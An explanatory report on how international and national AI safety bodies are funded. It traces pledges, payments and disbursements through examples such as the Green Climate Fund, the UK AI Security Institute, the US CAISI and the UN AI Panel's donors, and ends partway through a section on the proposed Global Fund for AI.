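# Paying for international AI safety institutions: pledges, payments and donor influence

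## How does money reach an international institution?

International AI safety institutions are bodies through which governments jointly study, test or oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A few exist, and there are continuing proposals for stronger ones. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks, including independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Such work costs money every year because testers need salaries, computing power, secure facilities and access to the models. An international body cannot levy taxes, so it relies on contributions from governments, foundations and companies.

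Some international bodies collect membership dues, but most of the money donors have promised to AI bodies is voluntary. Voluntary money usually starts as a pledge, a public promise that seldom has legal force. The money then has to go through a signature, a budget vote, a bank transfer, a grant decision and a second transfer before it can fund a working test laboratory, and it can shrink or stall at any of these steps.

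### Following $100 million

Suppose a government announces at a conference in December that it will give $100 million over the next four years to a new fund for AI testing. The donor and the fund are invented, but money reaches real funds through similar steps.

Announcing a pledge does not transfer any money. The World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)*, a glossary for international funds whose money the bank administers, defines a pledge as "a Donor's expression of interest to make a Contribution". A donor can pledge money that is not yet in any budget. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) surveyed recent announcements of money for AI in poorer countries and found that several did not clearly identify a source of funds.

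A donor then signs a contribution agreement, a binding document that turns the pledge into a commitment and fixes the currency, amount and payment dates. The invented donor takes a year to sign, and signs for only $80 million because the other $20 million was to be a loan and the finance ministry never settled its terms. Such a shortfall is realistic. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, wants every pledge signed within a year. But its *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) still listed a French loan of €415 million as unsigned on 31 July 2026, for a round whose pledging conference was in 2023.

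Delays in signing contribution agreements hurt a new institution most, because it has no earlier contributions to spend. The Green Climate Fund could not begin work until donors had signed agreements for more than half of their 2014 pledges. Donors reached that threshold in May 2015, and the fund approved its first projects that November, according to Climate Funds Update's *Green Climate Fund*.

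The invented agreement splits the $80 million into four instalments of $20 million, due each December and payable in the donor's own currency.

- **Year 1.** The first $20 million arrives on time, in cash.
- **Year 2.** The second arrives on time as a promissory note, a written promise to pay on demand, without interest. The fund counts it as paid, but cannot meet a payroll with it until it cashes the note. It cashes half in year 3 and half in year 4.
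- **Year 3.** The third instalment comes three months late, in March of year 4. By then the donor's currency has lost a tenth of its value against the dollar, and the fund receives $18 million.
- **Year 4.** The agreement made the last instalment a "qualified contribution", which means that the donor's legislature still had to approve it. A new parliament approves half. At the weaker exchange rate that comes to $9 million.

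The donor has now paid $67 million.

Real funds face the last two problems, exchange rates and politics, on a larger scale. Japan promised the Green Climate Fund about 165 billion yen in 2019. The fund's tables list that pledge as $1.5 billion, using a reference exchange rate fixed that year, but at the rate of 31 July 2026 the same yen were worth $1.05 billion. The fund's actual loss depends on when it exchanged them. Politics may also reduce a contribution even after the donor has signed an unconditional agreement. *DAILY UPDATES* (2026), the bulletin of a network of civil society observers called GCF Watch, reports that in May 2026 the British government told the fund it would halve its contribution from £1.6 billion to £0.8 billion, although it had already signed the agreement. Kairos Dela Cruz, who attends the fund's board meetings as an observer for civil society in developing countries,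 called the full sum a legal debt and said that no donor to the fund had done this before.

The fund then has to pass the money it has received to the laboratories that do the testing. In this example, its board approves $60 million in grants by the end of year 4 and holds back $7 million for running costs and reserves. The fund transfers each grant in stages, as the laboratories hire staff and report on progress. By the end of year 4 it has transferred $41 million, and only this amount counts as disbursement.

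| End of year | Signed | Counted as paid | Cash received | Grants approved | Disbursed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 8 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 38 | 22 |
| 4 | 80 | 67 | 67 | 60 | 41 |

*Invented example: cumulative amounts in millions of dollars, from a pledge of 100.*

Even the $41 million does not all pay for tests. If the recipients were UN agencies drawing on a joint UN fund, they would add 7% to programme costs for general overheads. The UN MPTF Office, which administers such funds, gives this standard rate in *UN pooled funding key concepts and terms*. About $2.7 million would go to overheads, leaving $38.3 million for the programme. The agencies would also have spent less than they had received, since they too spend grants over months or years.

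### Two gaps, and a rate that moves

After four years, the donor in the example has paid $33 million less than it pledged. It never signed an agreement for $20 million, its parliament refused $10 million, and exchange-rate changes reduced the value of its payments by $3 million. The fund has disbursed $26 million less than it received, and $19 million of that belongs to approved grants that it has not yet transferred. Pressing the donor can narrow only the first gap, because the second depends on how fast the fund approves projects and how fast the recipients can use the money.

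The second gap is also not a failure in itself, because a sensible fund does not pay out four years of salaries on the first day. But the gap can grow very large. On 30 September 2025 the World Bank, as trustee of the Green Climate Fund, recorded $13.5 billion in approved money awaiting transfer, along with $4.7 billion that the fund held as promissory notes.

The usual measure of the first gap is the conversion rate, the share of pledged money that donors have paid by a stated date. In the example, the rate is 20% after one year, 40% after two, 40% after three and 67% after four. Telling whether a donor is paying on time also requires the payment schedule, because the rate is 40% both at the end of year 2, when the donor has paid everything due, and at the end of year 3, when it has an instalment outstanding.

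The choice of denominator matters as much. The final rate is 84% when measured against the signed $80 million. A fund that quietly removes the unsigned $20 million from its list of pledges can report that higher figure without receiving more money.

The Green Climate Fund's figures show both effects. By 31 July 2026, donors had paid $5.5 billion of the $10.5 billion pledged in its current round, or 53%. They had paid more than 99% of their pledges for the previous round, which dates from 2019. The current round still had well over a year to run, since the fund's secretariat has proposed starting the next one in January 2028, so the lower figure does not show that donors have become much less reliable. The July table also still counted Britain's original pledge of $2 billion, half of which Britain has cancelled. Removing the cancelled half would raise the share paid to 58%, but only because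 a donor had broken its promise. The original pledges are therefore the better denominator for measuring whether donors keep their promises.

Organisations also define the same terms differently. The Green Climate Fund's table has a column for "disbursed" money, meaning cash and promissory notes that donors have given to the fund. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the standard statistics on aid, defines disbursement in its *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* as the release of funds to a recipient. A government can therefore report a disbursement on the day it pays an international fund, long before any laboratory receives the money. The UN's fund administrators use "commitment" for what a donor has signed, while the World Bank uses it for what a fund owes to its grantees. The OECD's *Concept of commitment in DAC statistics* (2022)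 requires a firm written obligation backed by an appropriation or available money, a test that the fourth instalment in the example would have failed. To interpret any published total, a reader needs to know who sent the money and who received it.

### Kinds of contribution

The $100 million was a voluntary contribution, money that a donor chooses to give and may stop giving. The main alternative is the **assessed contribution**, a membership due. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Data Standards for UN System Wide reporting of financial data* (2023) describes it as a fixed amount, calculated by an agreed formula, that states commit to pay when they sign a treaty. The formula can be based on the activity the organisation oversees. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) gives the example of the International Maritime Organization, which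 charges each member according to the tonnage of its merchant fleet. States that do not pay build up arrears and may lose privileges, as Lebanon lost its UN vote in 2023.

**Voluntary contributions** supplied 95% of the International Organization for Migration's 2024 budget, according to Curl's figures. They can be core or earmarked. **Core funding** is money that the institution may spend on any part of its approved budget. For example, when a government gives core funding to UNICEF, the UN children's agency, UNICEF decides whether to spend it on vaccines or accountants. **Earmarked funding** is money whose use the donor restricts, either by limiting it to one project or country or by attaching a condition, such as that none of it helps a country under the donor's sanctions.

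Earmarked money made up 61% of the UN system's revenue in 2021, compared with 21% from assessed contributions and 10% from voluntary core funding, according to the T20 (2023), a network of think tanks that advises the G20 group of large economies. The remaining 8% came from other activities. UNICEF, the UN Development Programme and the World Food Programme receive no assessed contributions.

An **in-kind contribution** consists of goods, services or people. AI testing already relies partly on these. When several governments jointly tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages, Australia's share included the expertise of researchers from its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Such gifts are hard to place in a table like the one above, since nobody transfers cash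 and the donor usually sets the value. **Private co-financing**, in which companies and foundations give money, computing credits or staff alongside governments, raises the same difficulty. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed an arrangement of this type, in which governments, businesses and philanthropies would provide regional pools of the processors on which AI runs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

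Institutions can also collect money through a **trust fund**, an account in which an administrator holds contributions, often from several donors, and pays them out under agreed rules. One example close to AI safety is the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund, whose *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists five participating UN organisations, including the UN Development Programme and the United Nations University. A **replenishment** is a periodic round in which donors pledge to a fund for the next several years. For the Green Climate Fund's third replenishment, its secretariat proposed two or three preparatory meetings from late 2026, a pledging conference by the end of 2027 and a four-year term.

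Unrestricted money can become earmarked as it passes from one institution to another. A government may give to the Green Climate Fund without restrictions, but when the fund passes the money to a UN agency for a particular project, the agency records it as earmarked. Anyone who adds the fund's income to the agency's counts the money twice. To avoid this in joint UN funds, the UN's accounting standard lets only the implementing agency report the money, while the fund's administrator reports only its fee.

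### The AI bodies that need the money

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. Five kinds of body matter most for questions of money, and their likely costs range from a few million to several billion dollars a year.

A scientific panel assesses the evidence on AI for governments. One example is the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), which the UN General Assembly established in its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

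A network of national institutes links government bodies that test AI models in their own countries and agree on methods together. The existing one is called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It dates from 2024 and has ten members, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute.

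A capacity-building fund would help poorer countries acquire skills, computing power, data and models. Guterres named a target of $3 billion for the UN's version in a speech that UN India reported, but the fund was still a proposal in November 2026.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines a version of an international inspectorate and of a joint laboratory. The inspectorate would check whether developers comply with international standards. The laboratory would bring researchers together to work on safety problems with shared computing power.

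The capacity-building fund has the largest target. Its purpose is to spread the benefits of AI, though people easily mistake it for safety money. Ho and colleagues matched the possible tasks of an international body against its possible aims. In their scheme, distributing access to AI helps spread its benefits but only "maybe" serves safe development, while setting safety standards and monitoring compliance do nothing to spread the technology.

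Guterres wants every country to be able to test whether AI systems work safely in its own languages and conditions, and a capacity-building fund could pay for some of that. But the fund planned in the UN's financing report would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and focus on providing a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models to countries that have almost none. Testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities needs specialised staff, secure facilities and the cooperation of a few companies. A donor could therefore pay its whole pledge to the capacity-building fund, on time and in cash, without financing any of these tests.

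## What do governments spend on testing advanced AI, and who pays for their joint work?

Most public bodies that test advanced AI are national, and their own governments pay for them. Britain plans to spend £60 million a year on its AI Security Institute. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, gives its counterpart $10 million. Some of these institutes also run tests together through an international network, which began without a common budget, and the members appear to cover their own costs.

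### Britain's four-year plan

Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), published research budgets in October 2025 that run to March 2030. The AI Security Institute has £66 million for 2025/26 and £240 million over the following four financial years, at £60 million a year. According to a footnote, the money "reflects planned activity to maintain current operations".

Maintaining current operations on that budget will be hard. It falls 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, and then stays flat in cash terms, so inflation reduces what it can buy every year. The table below shows the effect at two assumed rates of inflation.

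| Financial year | Planned budget | Value at 2% inflation | Value at 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 55.4 | 53.3 |

*£ million. The last two columns are in 2025/26 prices. The inflation rates are illustrations, not forecasts.*

By 2029/30 the institute's budget would buy 16% less than in 2025/26 if prices rose by 2% a year, and 19% less if they rose by 3%. Maintaining its 2025/26 purchasing power over the four years would take about £277 million at 2% inflation and £284 million at 3%. Planned funding is £37 million to £44 million less than that, a shortfall of more than half of one year's budget.

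The institute's actual loss of purchasing power could be larger or smaller than general inflation implies, because the prices of the specialist staff and computing power it buys may not follow the general rate. But it is doing worse than other parts of the same budget. DSIT's total research spending grows faster than inflation over the period, and the budget of the National Measurement System, which funds measurement science, rises from £130 million to £145 million. Of the nine organisations and programmes that DSIT lists, the AI Security Institute is the only one whose budget is the same in all four years.

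DSIT calls all these figures a guide, and it can move money between years or from programmes that underspend to those that do well. The institute could therefore lose part of its £60 million if it recruits slowly, or get more if it produces impressive results. Even so, a published four-year plan gives it a much better basis for hiring than the American institute has.

### America's yearly argument

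The American institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most of the documents about its budget still use the name CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department.

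Congress funds such bodies in two steps. An authorisation sets out a programme's purpose and how much Congress may give it, while an appropriation supplies the money. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Federal Budget IQ reported that Congress also set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's work on AI as a whole. NIST could follow both instructions and still give CAISI, its testing centre, less than $10 million.

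In practice CAISI had somewhat more. The Washington think tank IFP put CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026.

An appropriation can also go unspent for a while. In fiscal 2025 Congress gave NIST $51 million for AI, but NIST committed only $38 million that year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. It had 81 AI posts and the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, including CAISI's, but they suggest that a sudden increase in CAISI's budget would take time to produce more tests.

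For fiscal 2027, the administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI, an existing base of $11 million plus $16 million of new money. In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) put the total at $28 million, apparently because they measured the increase from the previous year's budget, while the formal request used a base already adjusted for inflation.

Under the formal request, about $11 million of the extra $16 million would go to rapid tests of American and foreign models for capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security, and $5 million to research and published evaluations. NIST wanted 34 new posts but budgeted for the equivalent of 25 people in the first year, because recruiting takes time. Their pay and benefits come to about $5 million, less than a third of the increase. Most of the rest is for research contracts, outside services, communications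 and utilities, and equipment.

NIST also told Congress that, with the funding increase, CAISI would publish eight test reports on the most advanced models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029. Without it, CAISI would publish four in 2027 and five a year from 2029.

Since then, CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre also had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the news agency that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Both could turn out to be right, which would leave the centre with more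 money but less independence.

### How much would be enough?

Congress has not agreed on the right size for CAISI. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, $7 million a year less than the administration had requested. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He conceded that nobody could yet say how much money the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want a dispute about money to endanger the bill.

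A version of the bill published by the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a possible study by the Commerce Secretary, with recommendations on the centre's powers and funding. The bill would only authorise the $20 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and could appropriate less.

IFP has made the most detailed public estimate of what CAISI's work would cost. It listed the tasks that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had given CAISI, then estimated the staff needed for each with help from people at leading testing organisations. It assumed a full cost of about $350,000 a year per technical employee. A minimal centre, able to run basic tests for the most serious risks, would cost $26 million a year, and a centre that could do everything on the list would cost $84 million. The larger budget includes about $25 million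 for developing tests and standards and about $14 million for running the tests and monitoring the field.

IFP wants a bigger CAISI, and its cost estimate covers tasks such as studying foreign competitors and promoting American standards, so an institute with a narrower job could cost less. The estimate is still useful because IFP published its assumptions and because its upper figure is close to what Britain already spends. The administration's request of $27 million would pay for roughly the minimal version. IFP also notes that the request came before the spring 2026 releases of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which it considers much more capable of carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models.

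Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026 without a full budget. Congress was funding agencies with a stopgap measure due to expire on 11 December, and the amounts for science agencies were still under negotiation in late November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The Associated Press story from that month still put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year.

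### The other institutes

Figures for other countries are older and harder to compare. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* collected several of them in 2024, and most are for start-up funding rather than yearly budgets.

| Institute | Amount | Period | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | Planned budget | DSIT |
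| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned budget | DSIT |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriation | Roll Call |
| US CAISI | About $15 million | Fiscal 2026 | Estimate, with half of a two-year loan | IFP |
| US CAISI | $27 million | Fiscal 2027 | Request to Congress | NIST |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | 2024 | Start-up money from existing budgets | Centre for Future Generations |
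| Canada's institute | C$50 million | 2024 to 2029 | Five-year allocation | Centre for Future Generations |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | 2022 | Start-up grant | Centre for Future Generations |
| Japan's institute | Unclear | 2024 | No clear figure | Centre for Future Generations |

Canada's allocation works out at C$10 million a year. Singapore's grant went to an existing centre that the government later made its safety institute, and it is unknown how much of the money was left by then. The Centre for Future Generations left South Korea out of its comparison because the country, which had joined the network by 2024, had not announced enough about its plans.

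The European figure needs the most careful reading because the EU AI Office's €46.5 million paid for enforcing the EU's AI Act as well as evaluating models. The office faced hiring constraints as well as financial ones. More than 100 days after its launch, it had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist, while the British and American institutes had each hired well-known researchers within about 80 days.

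### Who pays for joint tests?

Governments agreed to create the network of institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Just before that meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described the network as a "gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". It had no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions. The three researchers thought it should have a secretariat and a joint fund, among other things.

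They imagined a small secretariat with permanent places for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating places for other members. A joint fund could pay for this secretariat, keep projects going, and help members take part in the working groups if they could not otherwise afford to.

The network has since changed its name and carried out joint tests, and the known costs of those tests fit the looser arrangement. For example, the Australian government pays the researchers who joined the multilingual test whether or not they work on a joint test, so it mainly gives up the domestic work they put aside. The $11 million announced at the San Francisco meeting was for research and gave the network no operating budget.

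Working this way lets institutes start a test without waiting for a treaty, a pledging conference or a bank transfer, and no member can fall into arrears because nobody owes anything. It also suits secret work. Adan and colleagues thought that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. With a common budget, contributors outside that group would also have a claim to see what their money had paid for.

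Sharing some results would also save money, because an institute without access to a model could learn from another institute's tests. But Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will pass the results to other governments.

The arrangement is weak because joint work depends on what each government can spare. IFP's fully equipped CAISI would spend $10.2 million a year on distributing its findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry, slightly more than Congress appropriated for all of CAISI in fiscal 2026. The $16 million in new money that NIST requested for 2027 would not obviously help, since NIST assigned all of it to its own tests and evaluations. Britain's institute, whose budget is shrinking in real terms, will have to choose between international projects and tests that British ministers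 want.

A joint fund would not remove that pressure, since the same governments would have to pay into it. But it would make the cost visible, and the other members would see if one stopped paying. At present, a government can withdraw from joint work just by assigning its staff to something else.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings. Experts from many countries write it for an international readership, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the work. Britain organises the report. The Centre for Future Generations lists this among the British institute's tasks, under the report's early name, "State of Science Report".

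This makes the report's cost hard to find. DSIT's budget plan has one line for the institute and none for the report. The report could have a separate allocation, because the table leaves out about £3 billion of the department's research spending over the four years. But if the secretariat's money comes out of the institute's £60 million, the report is in effect a British gift to other governments, and funding it leaves less for testing because the institute's budget is flat.

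Relying on one host is simple, and reviewing published evidence takes far less money than running a testing laboratory, so the report can go ahead without a round of pledges. But a single spending decision in London could leave it without a secretariat, and the governments that use the report have no established share of the cost to take over.

### How the budgets compare with company spending

The Associated Press put the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies that Britain spends roughly $80 million a year. Adding the United States and Canada brings the total to about $100 million. Counting the European and Singaporean start-up money as if it were annual would roughly double that.

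Even $200 million, the higher total for the institutes, is small beside what the industry spends. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about $7 billion on computing power alone in 2024, most of it on research and development. That is about 35 times the institutes' total.

The United States government also spends far more on using AI than on testing it. Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (July 2026) reported that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme of 278 projects that use AI to speed up scientific research. That is 500 times CAISI's annual appropriation, though the money may cover several years.

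These ratios are easy to misuse because OpenAI's bill includes the cost of building models, and an institute can test a finished model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. IFP's method allows for this by setting computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or less than $6 million a year even for the $84 million version of CAISI. On that estimate, a government needs far less than a developer's budget to test models competently.

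Company spending harms the institutes more directly when they try to hire. The highest salary among the 34 posts in NIST's request is $169,279. IFP based its cost estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and still concluded that CAISI would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more, because it competes with industry for them.

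## What has been pledged to international AI bodies, and what has arrived?

Since 2024, announcements of funding for international work on AI have totaled more than $60 billion. The best-documented payments total $8.6 million and went to a UN fund that also pays for open-source software, digital public services and work with city governments.

Most of the difference comes from two targets, $60 billion for an African fund and $3 billion for a worldwide one. A target becomes a pledge only when somebody promises to pay part of it, so the ledger below is not a list of broken promises. "Unconfirmed" means the announcement alone does not show whether donors signed, paid or spent anything.

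| Body or fund | Announced | Committed | Paid | Disbursed | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel | Four donors | Sum unknown | Sum unknown | Sum unknown | Amounts, conditions, split between cash and in-kind |
| Global Dialogue | Appeal for travel money | Sum unknown | Sum unknown | Sum unknown | Size of the appeal |
| Digital Cooperation Fund (all subjects) | $8.6 million | $8.6 million | $8.6 million | $5.7 million | Share for AI, final spending |
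| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion target | None | None | None | – |
| Africa AI fund | $60 billion | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |
| Current AI | $400 million | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |
| Research money from the institutes' network | $11 million | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |

### Two new bodies without a new budget

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss the Panel's findings. It set aside no new money for either. In Resolution 79/325, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates". It also encouraged states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to make voluntary contributions, including travel support for participants from developing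 countries.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the Panel's secretariat, grew out of an envoy's office in December 2024. The Secretary-General asked for 10 new posts for it. A budget advisory committee recommended against all 10, and member states followed its advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, a notice from a civil society project on digital policy. The office had to begin with converted posts. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* describes it as having a handful of secure posts and depending heavily on voluntary funding.

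The United Nations' first budget proposal for 2026 included more money for the office. But the United Nations later cut the whole proposal to $3.24 billion, 15.1% less than the approved budget for 2025, with 18.8% fewer posts. These figures cover the whole organisation, so the office may have kept its increase.

The UN's contribution from its own budgets seems to be mostly staff. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's (2026) preliminary report, published in July, lists 21 secretariat staff. Nine came from the digital office, and three from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. The other nine were rapporteurs from elsewhere in the UN, including its telecommunications agency, its human rights office and UNESCO. If their usual employers went on paying them, the cost of the secretariat is spread across several organisations' accounts and would be hard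 to add up even with access to all of them. The list also doesn't show how much of their time each person gave.

The Panel's 40 members also contribute a large amount of time. The resolution makes no provision for paying them. Their co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, told a General Assembly briefing on 19 June 2026 that most of them attended two or three meetings a week while they wrote the report (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

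Travel is harder to absorb into existing budgets. The Panel held more than 60 virtual meetings before July but met in person only once during the drafting, for three days in Madrid in April. Bengio said that meeting settled the report's structure and scope with less than three months left. The Panel has no travel budget of its own, and Bengio, who wanted more such retreats, told the delegates, "It's necessary to continue funding such initiatives, please".

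### Four donors and no amounts

The last page of the preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund, for "financial and in-kind contributions" to the Panel's work, but gives no amounts. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, noted that the Panel's report also doesn't say whether the contributions came with conditions or how much was cash and how much was in-kind support. They saw these omissions as a weakness in the Panel's claim to independence.

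The donor list gives only names, so a government that lent one official for a month looks the same as one that paid for 40 people to meet in Madrid. Spain may have contributed by hosting that meeting, but the list does not confirm this.

The resolution's negotiators added a request for openness about money late in the process. The draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated in early June 2025 encouraged voluntary contributions but did not require disclosure. The United Nations (2025) draft of 24 June added that the contributions should be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and the final text kept those words. They do not specify whether a list of donors is enough or whether the amounts must be published too. The stricter reading seems better, because "full transparency" is a strange description of a list without amounts, and on that reading the Panel's contributions are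 not yet public.

Only three governments appear on the list of donors, although the Assembly has 193 members and adopted the resolution by consensus. The United States looks unlikely to join them. In February 2026, a US official named Lovelace said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", the Inquirer reported.

Potential donors also cannot be sure how long the Panel will last. Its members have three-year terms that began in February 2026, but the Assembly may decide on the Panel's future during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. A government that made a four-year pledge today could see the Panel change or close halfway through.

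### Looking for the Panel's money

The four donors' contributions would most likely appear in the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund, which appeals for money on the Panel's behalf. Amandeep Gill, who heads the UN's digital office, chairs the fund's steering committee and coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The Panel's report also lists one of the fund's contacts under fundraising and logistics.

The Digital Cooperation Fund's annual report for 2025, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), lists total commitments of $8.6 million as of March 2026. The fund's accounts, in the Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026), show that donors had paid $8,580,135 by 31 December 2025. The two sources' figures for each donor match almost to the dollar, except for a difference of about $1,100 in Singapore's contribution.

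So donors had already paid everything the fund counted as committed. The match also means the fund gained no visible new commitment between January and March 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel and the Panel first met. Japan and Spain appear on neither list, so they must have contributed to the Panel later, through another channel, or in kind.

The accounts list $753,086 from Germany, but the annual report dates that contribution to December 2023, well before the Panel existed. The Omidyar Network Fund paid $350,000 by the end of 2024 and another $400,000 in 2025. The second payment is the only one from the Panel's four donors that was made close to the Panel's creation. It may have been for the Panel, but the accounts do not show its purpose, and it could have been for any of the subjects the receiving fund covers.

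### An $8.6 million fund with several purposes

The Digital Cooperation Fund is small, but outsiders can follow its money further than they can follow the Panel's.

| | To end of 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments from donors | 7.16 | 1.42 | 8.58 |
| Interest | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Transfers to UN organisations | 2.80 | 2.88 | 5.68 |
| Money returned by UN organisations | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
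| Administrator's fees | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Balance at end of period | 4.39 | 3.09 | 3.09 |

*$ million, rounded.*

The fund's conversion rate of nearly 100% is less impressive than it looks beside the larger funds discussed earlier, because the fund measures payments against commitments, which exclude any promise that a donor never signed.

Donors' payments have also slowed. The Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2025) recorded $5.47 million in payments during 2024. In 2025, the year the Assembly created the Panel, payments fell 74% to $1.42 million. Only the Gates Foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund and Switzerland paid anything that year. Payments normally vary from year to year in a fund with a dozen donors, so one poor year does not prove that they have lost interest. But the fund transferred out twice as much in 2025 as it received.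 If transfers continued at the 2025 rate with no new payments, the remaining $3.1 million would last about 13 months.

Other UN funds had less trouble attracting donors. The Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office administers 88 joint UN funds, which received $817.8 million in 2025, according to its *MPTFO Operational Performance and Financial Resource Management*. The Digital Cooperation Fund received less than 0.2% of that.

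Half of the $5.7 million disbursed went to UNOPS, the UN's project services agency. The digital office received $1.8 million, the UN Development Programme $1.0 million and the United Nations University $62,000. The public accounts record these transfers and the $57,403 that UNOPS sent back, but not what the recipients spent. If the recipients charged the UN's standard 7% for overheads, about $370,000 of the total paid for general administration.

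The accounts also don't divide the money by subject. AI governance is one of the fund's four active areas. In 2025 its AI governance project kept scientists and policymakers involved while governments negotiated the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue. This diplomatic groundwork may well have been worth funding, but it gave nobody the capacity to test an AI model. Citing the full $8.6 million as money for AI safety would therefore be wrong, because part of it went to other subjects and the AI part went to diplomatic work.

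In its annual report, the fund asks for $4 million for safeguards on digital public infrastructure, $2 million for its work with mayors and $1.5 million for open-source software, all for its next projects. It also asks for contributions to the Panel and for money to bring a limited number of people from developing countries to the Dialogue, but gives no amount for either. Without a target, outsiders cannot tell what share of the Panel's costs four donors have covered.

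The Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026 with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The Assembly had arranged to hold it alongside an existing UN summit on AI, which probably saved money. Most delegations may have paid their own way, so the large attendance does not show that the appeal for travel money succeeded.

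### How the Global Fund for AI reached $3 billion

The proposed Global Fund for AI is much larger and has a longer history. In September 2024 the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts convened by the Secretary-General, recommended a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving every country basic AI capacity.

The advisory body thought that no existing fund had the size or the mandate for this. According to a 2025 UN summary, it complained that the UN's existing funds struggled to raise private money, had little expertise in AI and could not always pay anyone outside the UN system. The last complaint applies to the Digital Cooperation Fund, which has transferred money only to UN organisations and requires the outside partners it now admits to projects to bring their own resources. A donor who wanted to equip a national testing laboratory could not do so simply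 by giving the fund more money.

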